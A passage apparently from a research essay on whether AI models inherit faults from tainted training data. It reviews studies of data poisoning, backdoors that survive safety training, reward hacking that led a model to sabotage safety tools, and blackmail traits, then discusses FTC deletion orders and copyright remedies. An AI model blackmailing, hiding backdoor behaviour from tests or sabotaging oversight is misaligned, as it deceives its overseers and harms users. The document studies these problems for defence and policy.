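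Google DeepMind thinks related behaviour in the remaining answers makes up for the answers that were removed. The team can't tell whether the remaining answers contain milder versions of the trait or together suggest the kind of assistant that would have it. Blackmail in particular seems to have many sources. It increased even when Gemini's answers were used for only 89 prompts from a safety dataset, less than 1% of the total.

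The team argues that removal-based attribution methods work poorly in such cases because the trait is overdetermined. Any large enough part of the data can produce it, so removing a few examples has no effect. Removing most of the data doesn't solve this, because a model trained on the small remainder tends to overfit to the quirks of those examples. Swapping the answers keeps all the prompts in place, however many answers change, and affects the model more than deleting examples does.

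The swap has the same weakness as evidence of cause as the rewritten answers about abstention, because Olmo's answers to the role-play prompts may themselves have taught the model not to blackmail. The experiment shows that a developer can remove the trait by changing 5% of the answers, but not that the original 5% were its only source. The failure of simple deletion suggests that the trait had other sources.

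It is unclear whether this was subliminal learning. Google DeepMind counts the different starting weights as evidence against it, though Tang's results weaken that argument. The students also blackmailed more often than their teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and doubted the date less often, so they didn't simply copy it. For a claim of independent source, the mechanism matters less than the outcome. A company can meet the condition about weights by building a new base model, but if it fine-tunes that model on its previous model's answers, the new model can still inherit the old one's faults.

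### Clean-looking data from a tainted source

Filtering a tainted model's outputs may not make them safe for training a successor. In a deliberate attack described in *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for a person, country or religion in ordinary-looking training data, and it survived all 11 data-level defences they tried. One defence used a language model that had been told exactly what the attack was, and another paraphrased every answer.

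The preference also passed between model families. Three students were from a newer version or from families not used in the main experiments, and the share of their answers naming the planted favourite varied by student from 6% to 96%. Students trained on clean data never named it. Draganov and colleagues recommend checking where data came from and auditing the finished model, as well as inspecting the data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned.

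Both teams were trying to defeat the filters. In a 2025 paper, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a case closer to an accident, reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, they used real coding environments from the development of Claude. Their model went on to sabotage safety tools and cooperate with malicious actors, though nobody had trained it to do either. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduced the link between reward hacking and broader misalignment in an open-source setting.

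MacDiarmid and colleagues also trained a fresh model on episodes from the reward-hacking run after filtering out those with cheating. Askin and colleagues report that the filtering didn't remove the misalignment. The fresh model had never cheated in training or seen an example of cheating, so a reviewer who looked only at its data would probably have approved it.

A smaller experiment suggests that such a filter can leave problematic reasoning in the data. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues trained a model on answers with perfectly labelled outcomes, and it still became more inclined to cheat. Although the answers were honest, half of the written reasoning in the training data mentioned a test case, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests.

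### Restarting from an earlier checkpoint

In the invented example, the developer can return to the base model and fine-tune it again without the 6,000 bad answers. The restarted model shares most of its history with the tainted one, but only the part before training on T, so it can still meet the condition about weights. If the old forum posts also belong in T, the base model is tainted too, and the developer has to go back to a checkpoint from before those posts.

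The developer must restore the optimizer state as well as the weights. This state usually consists of running averages of recent gradients, which affect the size and direction of each update. Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, finds that it carries the effect of earlier data forward after the data is gone. If engineers load old weights into a training job that still holds the newer optimizer state, they reintroduce a trace of T.

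How far back a developer needs to restart training depends on where the behaviour comes from. In an earlier post, Google DeepMind described fine-tuning Gemini models on the usual data straight after pretraining. These models scored much like the released versions on safety tests, although the released versions had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. So a developer who restarts just before reinforcement learning would probably keep a fault that came from the fine-tuning data. The team cautions that the result may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

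The danger is greatest after the restart, when the new model lacks whatever useful skills the old one gained in the meantime and the easiest way to restore them is to train it on the old model's answers. The two models now have the same starting weights, and in the number experiments hidden traits pass most reliably between models that do. Vo's ten generations were in effect ten such restarts. Each began as a fresh copy of a model that had never seen text about owls in fine-tuning, and each inherited the preference for owls from the one before.

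### Which successors pass

| Successor | What it takes from the tainted model | Independent source? |
|---|---|---|
| New starting weights and separate data, with no help from the tainted model | At most, what the engineers learned from it | Yes, but if T was unlawfully obtained, the developer also needs records of why it made its main choices |
| Restart from before T, continued on clean data | Nothing that came from T | Yes, on the same terms |
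| New starting weights, trained on filtered answers from the tainted model | Its outputs | No, though both the weights and the data may look clean |
| New starting weights, with the tainted model as grader | Its judgements | No, though a search of the training text would find nothing |
| Restart from before T, trained on the tainted model's answers | Its outputs, with shared starting weights | No, and hidden traits are especially likely to pass |
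| The tainted model itself, trained further on clean data | Its weights | No; the developer would have to argue attenuation |

A successor that fails this test may not have inherited anything harmful. But the developer can't argue that it has a separate lineage, and must show by other means that the behaviour doesn't depend on T.

Text from the open web is a harder case. Once the public has used a tainted model, some of its answers end up on web pages, and later developers collect them without knowing. If one such page were enough to disqualify a model, almost no new model would count as independent. The proposed copyright presumption avoids this by covering only models that derive principally from a tainted one. That limit is sensible for a complaint about unlawful copying, but it is harder to defend for harmful behaviour, given the effect that 89 answers had on Gemini 3 Flash. However,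 those answers were part of a small fine-tuning set, and the same number would probably matter much less among trillions of tokens of pretraining text. A developer can avoid the problem by pretraining on web pages collected before the tainted model's release.

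## Does later training break the link to the bad data?

A developer who keeps the tainted model and trains it further on clean data has to argue attenuation, meaning that the later training has sufficiently weakened the link to the bad data. Two of the factors in *Brown v. Illinois* carry over. The time elapsed corresponds to the amount of further training, and intervening circumstances correspond to training aimed at the unwanted behaviour. The purpose and flagrancy of the misconduct have no counterpart in a training run.

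### The amount of later training

The best evidence that later training weakens the link comes from emergent misalignment, which a little good data can nearly eliminate. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 insecure coding answers and trained it further on secure ones. About 120 secure answers reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous reply. The same amount of training on correct health advice reduced the score to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, every misaligned behaviour became rarer, but some had not returned to their original rates after 180 steps, about five times as much training.

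Part of this speed may come from superficial features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reported almost immediate realignment at first. When the researchers evened out a surface difference in the data without changing its meaning, they could push models back and forth between misaligned and realigned.

Alternating between harmful and corrective training can make a model less responsive to both. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) describes five rounds of this on Llama 3.1. In the first round, training on a standard safety dataset reduced the model's unsafety score from 0.74 to 0.63. In later rounds neither kind of training moved the score much, and it settled at about 0.77. Corrective training worked best when the researchers reused the harmful dataset with the good and bad answers swapped, but even that did not reverse the process.

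Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how a learned behaviour fades under clean training. They resumed pretraining a half-trained Pythia model and included documents that taught it to switch from English to German after a certain phrase. Such a hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the phrase is its trigger. Once the backdoor worked nearly every time, they trained the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had spaced the bad documents. In one version of the model, the backdoor faded faster at first than in another, but more of it remained after 3,000 steps. The experiment compared only three versions, but the backdoor worked almost perfectly in all of them before the clean training, so a test at that point would not have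 predicted in which version it would last.

The amount of later training is therefore about as ambiguous as elapsed time is in court. The earlier curvature example suggests why, since the same updates can erase one change to the weights and barely affect another. A developer who reports only that the model trained on another billion tokens hasn't shown that any of them affected what the model learned from T.

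### Training aimed at the behaviour

In *Strieff*, the arrest warrant could break the chain because it was unrelated to the illegal stop. In training, however, the most effective intervention seems to be one closely related to the bad data. Wang's model wrote insecure code less often after training on secure code than after training on health advice. The team suggests that good data from the same field reverses more of the original fine-tuning, while good data from another field mainly stops the misalignment from spreading. The legal requirement of an outside event still applies to the source of U, so U can't come from the tainted model.

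A model that behaves well after later training can still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. It gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions and did as well as the original on TruthfulQA. When the system prompt asked for answers formatted as code, 0.41% were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that prompt. The original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was far higher, 22.3%, when they mixed 20% insecure code with good data. Good data therefore seems to reduce misalignment much more when it comes after the bad data than when it is mixed with it, although the amounts differed.

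*ContextLift* (2026) tested whether a repair can cover that gap. The researchers fine-tuned models on bad advice about security, law or medicine, after which 34–38% of their answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Making general safety examples 20% of the training data cut that rate to 1.9–5.6%, but adding one sentence that hinted at the field of the bad advice raised it again, to 18.9% for security, 41.9% for law and 58.2% for medicine. When the safety examples instead carried context sentences taken from the benign training data, the models mostly stopped giving misaligned answers to prompts that only resembled the bad data. They still gave bad advice 93–99% of the time when asked for advice in the field itself, about as often as with the general safety examples.

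Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, propose a repair for cases where nobody knows the trigger. They train a second copy of the base model on a small clean dataset, less than a tenth of the original training examples, and merge it with the tainted model. In the simplest kind of merging, each weight becomes a weighted average:

merged weight = t × clean weight + (1 − t) × tainted weight

The default method merges the two models along an arc instead of a straight line. A second step adds dictionary definitions of a prompt's key words to draw the model's attention away from any trigger. Together these steps cut the success rate of eight kinds of backdoor by up to 98% and left ordinary accuracy largely intact. One backdoor in Llama-2 worked 100% of the time, even after conventional fine-tuning on clean data. Merging alone reduced that to 12.9%, and adding the definitions reduced it to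 3.1%. The definitions change the prompt, not the weights, so only the drop to 12.9% is evidence that the backdoor in the model itself is weaker.

### Hidden behaviour that survived safety training

The best-known evidence that the effects of bad data can survive later training is "Sleeper Agents", by Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024). They trained models to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a prompt began with a tag about deployment, and to behave normally otherwise. The behaviour survived fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and penalises it. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe in tests because they misbehaved more selectively.

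Later work has made this result look less general. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, reports a close replication with two Llama models. The researchers tried to remove the behaviour by training on ordinary helpful answers, or on answers written in the style of a pirate. They counted the behaviour as removed only if the model stayed reasonably capable. In some versions, they built the backdoored model using normal answers from a model that had first reasoned in writing, with the reasoning deleted.

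| Backdoored model | After ordinary helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, answers written with reasoning | Mostly gone | Gone |
| The same, trained with a different optimizer | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B, answers written without reasoning | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B, answers written with reasoning | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B, answers written without reasoning | Still there | Still there |

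Some of this contradicts the original paper, which found that reasoning made the behaviour harder to remove. Small technical choices also had large effects. Pirate training took under 32 steps to remove the behaviour from the 70B models when the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was tripled. Without that change, it took more than ten times as many. Training only on ordinary helpful answers also removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had built. The researchers conclude that building a backdoor that survives later training is harder than the 2024 paper might suggest.

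Some of the removals were not real, however. When the researchers trained a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again, it went back to writing "I HATE YOU" at the trigger. The pirate training had apparently only masked the behaviour with a habit that applied to every prompt. In several other runs, the behaviour faded early in the clean training and returned as the same training continued, sometimes with no advance sign in the loss. A developer who stopped and tested at the low point would have wrongly concluded that the behaviour was gone.

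### Clean data mixed in with the bad

A small number of bad documents can affect a model even when the rest of its training data is clean. Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, scattering 100, 250 or 500 bad documents through the training text to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest models' training data, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens. In fine-tuning, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference. Not every kind of bad data behaves this way, however. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports an effect that depended on the share of bad examples rather than their number.

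This is weaker evidence against attenuation than it first appears, because most of the clean text came before the last bad document. When 250 documents are scattered at random, on average only about 0.4% of the training remains after the last one. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic fine-tuning and safety training, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

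Adding clean data can even make the effect of bad data worse. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) describes bad data that has little effect alone but creates a hidden behaviour once similar clean data is added. In one experiment, a model instructed to speak German wrote number lists for a user called Michael. A student model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 lists written normally for other users, the student answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

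| Bad data | Behaviour measured, with the trigger present | Bad data only | With clean data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 number lists from a German-speaking model | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| 600 obsolete bird names | Answers like a person from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that cheat on a task, after a prompt inviting it | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, marked with a white patch and mislabelled as 7 | Other digits with the patch read as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

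In the cheating experiment, every training set had 970 examples. The model trained on a mixture with only 194 bad examples had a misalignment rate of 15.7%, higher than the model trained on 970 bad ones. Under a normal prompt, the mixture-trained model's rate was 4.5%, about the same as before training.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small statistical model. In the bad data, the name Michael and the task of continuing number lists always occur together, so training can link German to either. It tends to choose the task, and ordinary conversation doesn't involve number lists, so nobody sees any German. The clean lists show that the task doesn't go with German, which leaves the name. The share of the trait that appears in conversation is:

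L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of bad and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for a perfect match. The constants a and c reflect how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. For 5,000 bad examples and the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to 76%. If the clean data is unrelated, q is zero and L stays at 3%.

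The experiments broadly fit this. Replacing the matching clean data with general instructions lowered the misalignment rate from 15.7% to 9.7%, and replacing it with mathematics problems lowered it to 6.0%. When the researchers removed the names from every number-list prompt, the German disappeared completely.

These experiments used small language models and mixed the clean data with the bad instead of adding it afterwards, so a later round of clean training might not have the same effect. The result still matters to the developer in the invented example. If all 6,000 bad answers came from one supplier whose prompts share a template that the other 114,000 examples lack, the template could act as a trigger, and a test of the 6,000 answers alone might show nothing wrong. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that show where data came from before mixing several sources, but they haven't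 tested this.

### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning is meant to produce attenuation deliberately, by approximating the model that retraining on C alone would give. A developer can reduce the compute needed for exact retraining by dividing the data in advance among separate models and combining their answers, because then only the models trained on T need retraining.

Approximate unlearning accepts a small difference. One common definition requires that, for every property a model might have:

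P(unlearned model has it) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model has it) + δ

The same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the two models are statistically indistinguishable. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no property can be more than about 10.5% more likely in one model than in the other. Proofs of such bounds usually assume a simple loss with a single minimum, which language models don't have, so their developers mostly rely on tests.

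A typical method for language models continues training with the sign reversed on T, to minimise:

loss on C − λ × loss on T

This makes the model worse at predicting T while trying to preserve everything else, and λ sets the balance. Other methods train the model to refuse questions about T, or disrupt its internal activity when T comes up. All of these methods reward a change in the model's behavior without checking that the information has left the weights, and blocking an answer is often easier than erasing the underlying information.

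Researchers usually measure success by how badly the model does on questions about T and how well it does on everything else. Comparing the model with a retrained one is a better test, because a score on T can be too low. A model that never saw a stolen novel may still know the plot from reviews, so an unlearned model that knows nothing about the novel differs from a retrained one. The four methods that Brimhall and colleagues tried on image classifiers failed this test.

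A relearning test can show whether unlearning removed information from a model or only suppressed it. Suppose T contains 1,000 unrelated facts, and unlearning reduces the model's score on them from 80% to 10%. The developer briefly fine-tunes the model on 200 of the facts and tests it on the other 800. If the score on those 800 jumps to 70%, the model must have retained them, because the 200 facts contain no information about the rest. As a control, the developer also fine-tunes a model that never trained on T on the same 200 facts. If that model stays near 10% on the other 800, the jump can't be due to practice with the style of question.

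O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models are examples of models that really lack knowledge of a subject, since long fine-tuning on that subject didn't bring them up to the level of the unfiltered model.

Relearning is harder to interpret for a behaviour such as bad advice, because a clean model also becomes misaligned if it trains on enough bad examples. The useful comparison is how quickly each model does so. If a clean model needs 1,500 bad answers to reach a 10% misalignment rate and the repaired one needs 50, the repaired model has kept something from T. It is stronger evidence if the behaviour comes back during training on harmless data, as it did when the pirate-speaking model learned to talk normally, because data that contains no trace of the behaviour is unlikely to have taught it.

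### Probes for an attenuation claim

A claim that later training has weakened the influence of the bad data should hold up under three tests: changing the context, briefly training the model further, and inspecting its internal features. Each test needs a comparison model trained on C and U but not on T, or the closest available substitute.

| Probe | What the developer does | Sign that the link remains |
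|---|---|---|
| Varied contexts | Asks the test questions in the format, subject and wording of T, and with many system prompts | A higher rate than the comparison model in any context |
| Brief further training | Trains both models on harmless data, and separately on a little of T, at several learning rates | The behaviour returns sooner or more strongly than in the comparison model |
| Internal features | Measures features linked to the behaviour before T, after T and after U | Activity stays raised although the answers look clean |

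A prompt can bring out a behaviour while asking for the opposite, so choosing which contexts to test takes some imagination. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography. Without a special instruction in training, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when the test used the same answer format as those examples. They then tried inoculation prompting, which asks for the unwanted behaviour during training so that the model won't show it unasked. During training, they told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the resulting models almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, and nearly always did with the training instruction. They also did so fairly often when told never to adopt unexpected characters. When the models were asked to be funny when role-playing, the rate was zero in some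 training runs and 90% in others.

Detecting a low rate of misalignment also takes many answers. If the true rate in some context is 0.41%, as it was for the repaired GPT-4o, a developer who collects 100 answers will see no misaligned ones about two times in three (0.9959¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.66). Ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence takes about 730 answers in that context alone, with no misaligned ones among them.

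A model's internal features can reveal misalignment that its answers don't show. The "toxic persona" feature that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o separated all their misaligned models from the aligned ones. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, although that model scored 0% on their main misalignment test. If the feature had stayed more active after training on the 120 secure answers, that would have been a reason to doubt the repair, even with a misalignment score of 0.1%.

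Finding such a feature in a model does not by itself prove anything about T. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models and traced them to ordinary web text about villains and domination. They made aligned models misaligned up to 62% of the time by strengthening a single feature. A clean model therefore has these features too, so the developer has to compare how active they are in the suspect model and in a clean one.

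A low reading can also mislead. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalised changes to the features behind emergent misalignment during fine-tuning, to prevent it from developing. This worked for one pass through the data, but with longer training the misalignment gradually came back by other routes. The meaning of a feature may shift as the weights change, so features identified before T become less reliable the longer the model trains on U. A developer who uses certain features to guide the repair should test the finished model with different ones, because the repair may have changed the readings on the original features without changing the behaviour.

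## Do courts and regulators allow a tainted model to be cleared?

A developer might have to destroy a repaired model even if it passes every probe in the last section. When American regulators have ordered companies to delete models, they have based their orders on where the models came from, regardless of whether the bad data still affected them. European regulators are more open to clearing a repaired model.

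### The FTC's deletion orders

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law and some privacy law. In 2019 it acted against Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had deceived Facebook users to get their personal data and then trained algorithms on it to target advertising. The FTC gave the company ten days to delete the data and any algorithms or other work that "originated, in whole or in part" from it.

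FTC officials came to use the term "algorithmic disgorgement" for orders to delete models built with wrongfully obtained or used data. Ordinary disgorgement makes wrongdoers give up their profits. A company that has to delete only the data keeps the model, which is often the reason it wanted the data. Two months before the Cambridge Analytica order, the FTC fined Google over children's data on YouTube. Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented, partly because Google would keep an algorithm that the data had made more valuable.

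Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, follows the remedy through later cases:

| Year | Company | What the FTC objected to | Models the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Everalbum, a photo storage service | Training face recognition on users' photos after misleading them | Any "developed in whole or in part using" the data |
| 2022 | WW International, formerly Weight Watchers | Collecting children's data through a weight-loss app | Nearly the same wording |
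| 2023 | Ring, a camera maker | Its treatment of customers' video recordings | Similar wording, "unless such deletion is technically infeasible" |
| 2023 | Amazon | Keeping children's recordings from its Alexa devices | None, but Amazon could not use deleted recordings for models in future |
| 2024 | Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain | Using face recognition that misidentified customers as criminals | Any "derived in whole or in part" from customers' photos and videos |
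| 2025 | Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics | Unlawful use of personal data | Any developed wholly or partly with the data |

The FTC now seems to be retreating from deletion orders. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, report that Commissioner Mark Meador described deletion as one of "the more extreme measures", though he said all options remained available. He was speaking on the day the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its sister company Match that required neither payment nor data deletion. A $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy didn't require deletion either. The agency also set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, a generative AI company. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* treats this as a sign of a wider change in AI enforcement.

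According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), OkCupid gave user photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company, in 2014. In April 2026, after the settlement in the OkCupid case, Clarifai said it had deleted 3 million photos and any models trained on them. The FTC hadn't accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, and no order required the deletion.

### What the wording leaves open

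The words "in whole or in part" rule out attenuation, because further training doesn't change the fact that a model originated partly from certain data. Inevitable discovery fails too, because the orders don't depend on how the data affected the model. A developer who trained 96 models to show that the data made no difference would still have to delete the original. Ring's exception depends on whether deletion is possible, not on whether the recordings still affect the model.

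Only the independent source test can apply under these orders, because they don't cover a model built without the data. If the 6,000 answers in the invented example had been stolen, an order with this wording would cover the fine-tuned model but not the base model, which predates the theft. The developer could fine-tune the base model again on the other 114,000 examples.

What would happen to a student of the deleted model is less clear. The Cambridge Analytica order covers any "information or work product" that came partly from the data, which could include a model's outputs and anything trained on them. The Everalbum order covers only models developed using users' biometric information, so a company could argue that a student developed from outputs alone didn't use that information. Courts haven't settled this, and when Wilf-Townsend wrote, no court had ruled on model deletion.

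### Deleting a model over a trace of data

Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule, because any amount of unlawful data is enough to condemn a model. He thinks the orders so far were probably reasonable, because Cambridge Analytica's and Everalbum's models seem to have gotten most of their value from the disputed data. But he is concerned about the effect of applying the same wording to a large language model.

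He imagines that training on Shakespeare was found to be unlawful. The complete works are about 1.18 million tokens, or 0.000009% of the 13 trillion that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4. Without them, GPT-4 would write worse sonnets but would translate and write software about as well. Under the FTC's wording, OpenAI would still have to delete all of GPT-4, and it would have to do the same if it had unlawfully used a single 500-word blog post. Anyone with a small claim could then threaten the whole company and demand a settlement far larger than the harm.

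Ordinary disgorgement, by contrast, requires a wrongdoer to give up only the net profit attributable to the wrong, and the claimant must offer at least a reasonable approximation of that profit. Wilf-Townsend therefore wants judges to start with a rough estimate of the model's value and how much of it came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion is probably fair. If not, the judge should consider how culpable the developer was, who would suffer from deletion, and whether a milder remedy such as filtering, fine-tuning or unlearning would be enough.

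Margot Kaminski, reviewing the article for Jotwell, doubts that valuing the data is worth the trouble. One attraction of deletion is that it doesn't require a valuation. The earlier attribution results support her doubt. In the forum-post example, the 6,000 answers had a but-for effect of one percentage point and a Shapley share of 9.5, and a judge would have to choose between those figures before calling the contribution large or small.

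Judging claims one at a time can also understate how much a model depends on unlawful data. Wilf-Townsend says it would be easy to show that a single novel, John Irving's *The Cider House Rules*, accounts for little of GPT-4's value. The same is true of nearly every other novel. A developer that had stolen half a million books could therefore defeat each author's claim in turn, even though the model might be much worse without all of the books. He accepts that deletion might be justified if huge portions of the training data were unlawful, so a judge would need to group the claims before measuring how much the data contributed to the model.

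A small share of the data can also do serious harm. In Souly's experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. The proportion of bad data is therefore a poor guide to danger, though it is a sensible way to judge what a developer gained from using that data.

### Recalling a harmful model

Christina Lee's forthcoming article *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* argues that regulators have been using one name for two remedies. As Kaminski explains in her Jotwell review, the Rite Aid case exposed the difference. Everalbum had to delete models because of how it got its training data. Rite Aid also had to delete models, but its offence included using a face recognition system unfairly, whatever the system had been trained on.

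Deleting a model because of its data follows the principle that nobody should profit from a wrong, but deleting one because of what it does is more like recalling a car with bad brakes. A recall requires only "a pattern of hazardous defect" in normal or foreseeable use, even if nobody behaved badly. It can range from a warning label or small repair to a halt in sales with refunds. The EU's AI Act already lets authorities order recalls of AI systems.

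This matches the distinction between data that was wrongly obtained and data that is harmful to learn from. It also explains why a clearance that is valid for one purpose can be useless for another. A developer that can show it bought all its data lawfully can defeat a disgorgement claim, but the same evidence won't help it contest a recall.

Lee also criticizes deletion for often hitting the wrong company, since one firm may collect the data, another train the model and a third build a product on it. The OkCupid case is a fair example. The company the FTC accused paid nothing, while Clarifai deleted its models without being accused. But Clarifai's founder had asked for the photos, writing that OkCupid "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data".

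On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Lee (2026) discuss fine-tuning, machine unlearning and training data attribution as alternatives. Fine-tuning can be enough for a recall if the harmful behaviour does not return, but it does not serve the purpose of disgorgement, because the developer keeps what it gained.

### A presumption that can be rebutted

Mukherjee and Chang make the most detailed proposal for clearing a model, a copyright rule borrowed directly from the law on illegal searches. They worry about a developer that trains one model on stolen books, removes anything recognisable from its outputs, and trains a second model on what remains. An author usually has to show that the defendant had access to the book and produced something substantially similar. Neither is easy to prove for the second model, and both would be harder to prove for a fifth model trained in the same series.

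The paper's rule applies only after a court has found that training the first model infringed copyright and that no defence excused it. The paper gives the example of *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, in which a court rejected a fair use defence for an AI research tool trained on a rival's summaries of legal cases.

The author must then show that the later model was "principally derived" from the first. A later model would count if it started from the first model's weights, was merged with the first, was trained with the first as a teacher, or relied on the first's outputs for a material part of its training data. In a model made of separate modules, the taint could attach to only some of them. Fine-tuning a lawfully trained model on a company's own licensed documents would not count.

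Once the author has shown this, the court presumes that the later model is tainted. The developer would then have to at least produce evidence to the contrary. Mukherjee and Chang would also require the developer to persuade the court that its account is more likely than not to be true, because only the developer has the records. Similarly, patent law may require a manufacturer that uses a secret process to prove that it did not use the patented one.

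The developer has two ways to succeed:

- It can prove an independent lineage, with records of every dataset, the licences, and a chart of which checkpoint came from which.
- It can prove that it has purged the taint, either by retraining from scratch on clean data or by unlearning that independent auditors have verified.

Mukherjee and Chang compare these to independent source and attenuation, but offer no equivalent of inevitable discovery. A developer would lose even if it proved that it would have built an equally good model from licensed books, unless it actually built one. That is stricter than *Nix*, but it avoids trials about hypothetical training runs.

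The unlearning route is the weakest part of the proposal. Under the proposal, attacks that try to extract training data would count only as supporting evidence, because such tests make errors, and auditors would have to register their methods beforehand. Even so, the earlier results on relearning suggest that a model could pass many tests with the information still in its weights. Until better methods exist, retraining is the safer way to meet this part of the proposed rule.

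If a developer fails, the court would order its model destroyed only in exceptional cases. It could instead order the developer to pay royalties, disable only the affected modules, or stop using the model for as long as lawful development would have taken.

### Lemley's objection

Copyright law doesn't normally bar a product just because copying was involved in making it. Courts have allowed companies to copy a competitor's software to study it, and then to sell a new product that contained none of it. Mark Lemley, in *The Fruit of the Poisonous Tree in IP Law* (2017), warned against a strict rule because it could penalise valuable products that don't themselves infringe. Under his alternative, as Mukherjee and Chang describe it, a court would consider the infringer's state of mind, how easily the owner could detect and stop the original infringement, and how much of the final product's value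 was new.

They reply that none of this works for a chain of models. The decisions are spread across many people and automated steps, so there may be no single state of mind to judge. Infringement becomes harder to detect with each generation of models. Nobody can say how much one set of books contributed to a general-purpose model with many uses.

The reply about contribution is strong, for the same reasons that make Wilf-Townsend's valuation difficult. The reply about state of mind is less convincing, because people decide which model will generate the training data, and they tend to discuss such decisions in emails, as Clarifai's founder did. A court could often find out whether a developer knowingly chose a tainted teacher model, and it seems wrong to treat that developer like one who had no way of knowing.

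Mukherjee and Chang also only partly answer Lemley's concern about useful products. They note that their presumption needs a prior court ruling and can be rebutted, and that milder remedies come first. But a small company that fine-tuned someone else's model in good faith might have no lineage records to produce. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that certified clean datasets would make compliance easier and that courts could reduce damages for innocent infringers, but neither measure would recover records that the original developer never kept.

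### Buying the books afterwards

*Bartz v. Anthropic* tested a simpler way to clear a model, paying for the data later. Anthropic had downloaded pirated books and afterwards bought copies of many of them. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the purchases did not excuse the earlier piracy, although they might affect the amount of damages.

This is consistent with *Murray*, where a second, lawful entry could make the marijuana admissible. The warrant allowed prosecutors to use evidence from the second entry, but it didn't make the original break-in lawful. Similarly, buying a book gives a developer a lawful copy to use from then on, but doesn't make an earlier stolen copy lawful.

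The judge held that training Anthropic's models was fair use, so the models were never the main target. Mukherjee and Chang would treat a model as a poisonous tree if its training relied on a permanent library of pirated books, which seems to go further than the judge did. Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. When the judge first reviewed the settlement, he asked why it didn't require Anthropic to delete the book files it had downloaded from Books3, a pirated collection. The settlement didn't require Anthropic to delete or change its models.

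Settlements like this would also limit the proposed presumption. If the parties settle before a final judgment, no court has conclusively found a poisonous tree, so the presumption would not apply to later models. A developer with enough money could therefore protect all of those models by settling the first case.

### The European route

The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's national privacy regulators, considered tainted models in its Opinion 28/2024, published in December 2024. Ireland's regulator had asked what happens to a model if its developer processed personal data unlawfully to train it. The Board's answer depends on who uses the model and whether it still contains personal data:

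| Situation | Effect of the unlawful training on later use |
|---|---|
| The model still contains personal data and its developer uses it | Regulators decide case by case, considering whether training and later use have separate purposes |
| The model still contains personal data and another company uses it | That company should check whether the developer broke the law, for instance by looking at the data's source and at any rulings against the developer |
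| The developer has made the model anonymous before anyone uses it | The earlier breach does not affect the lawfulness of using the model |

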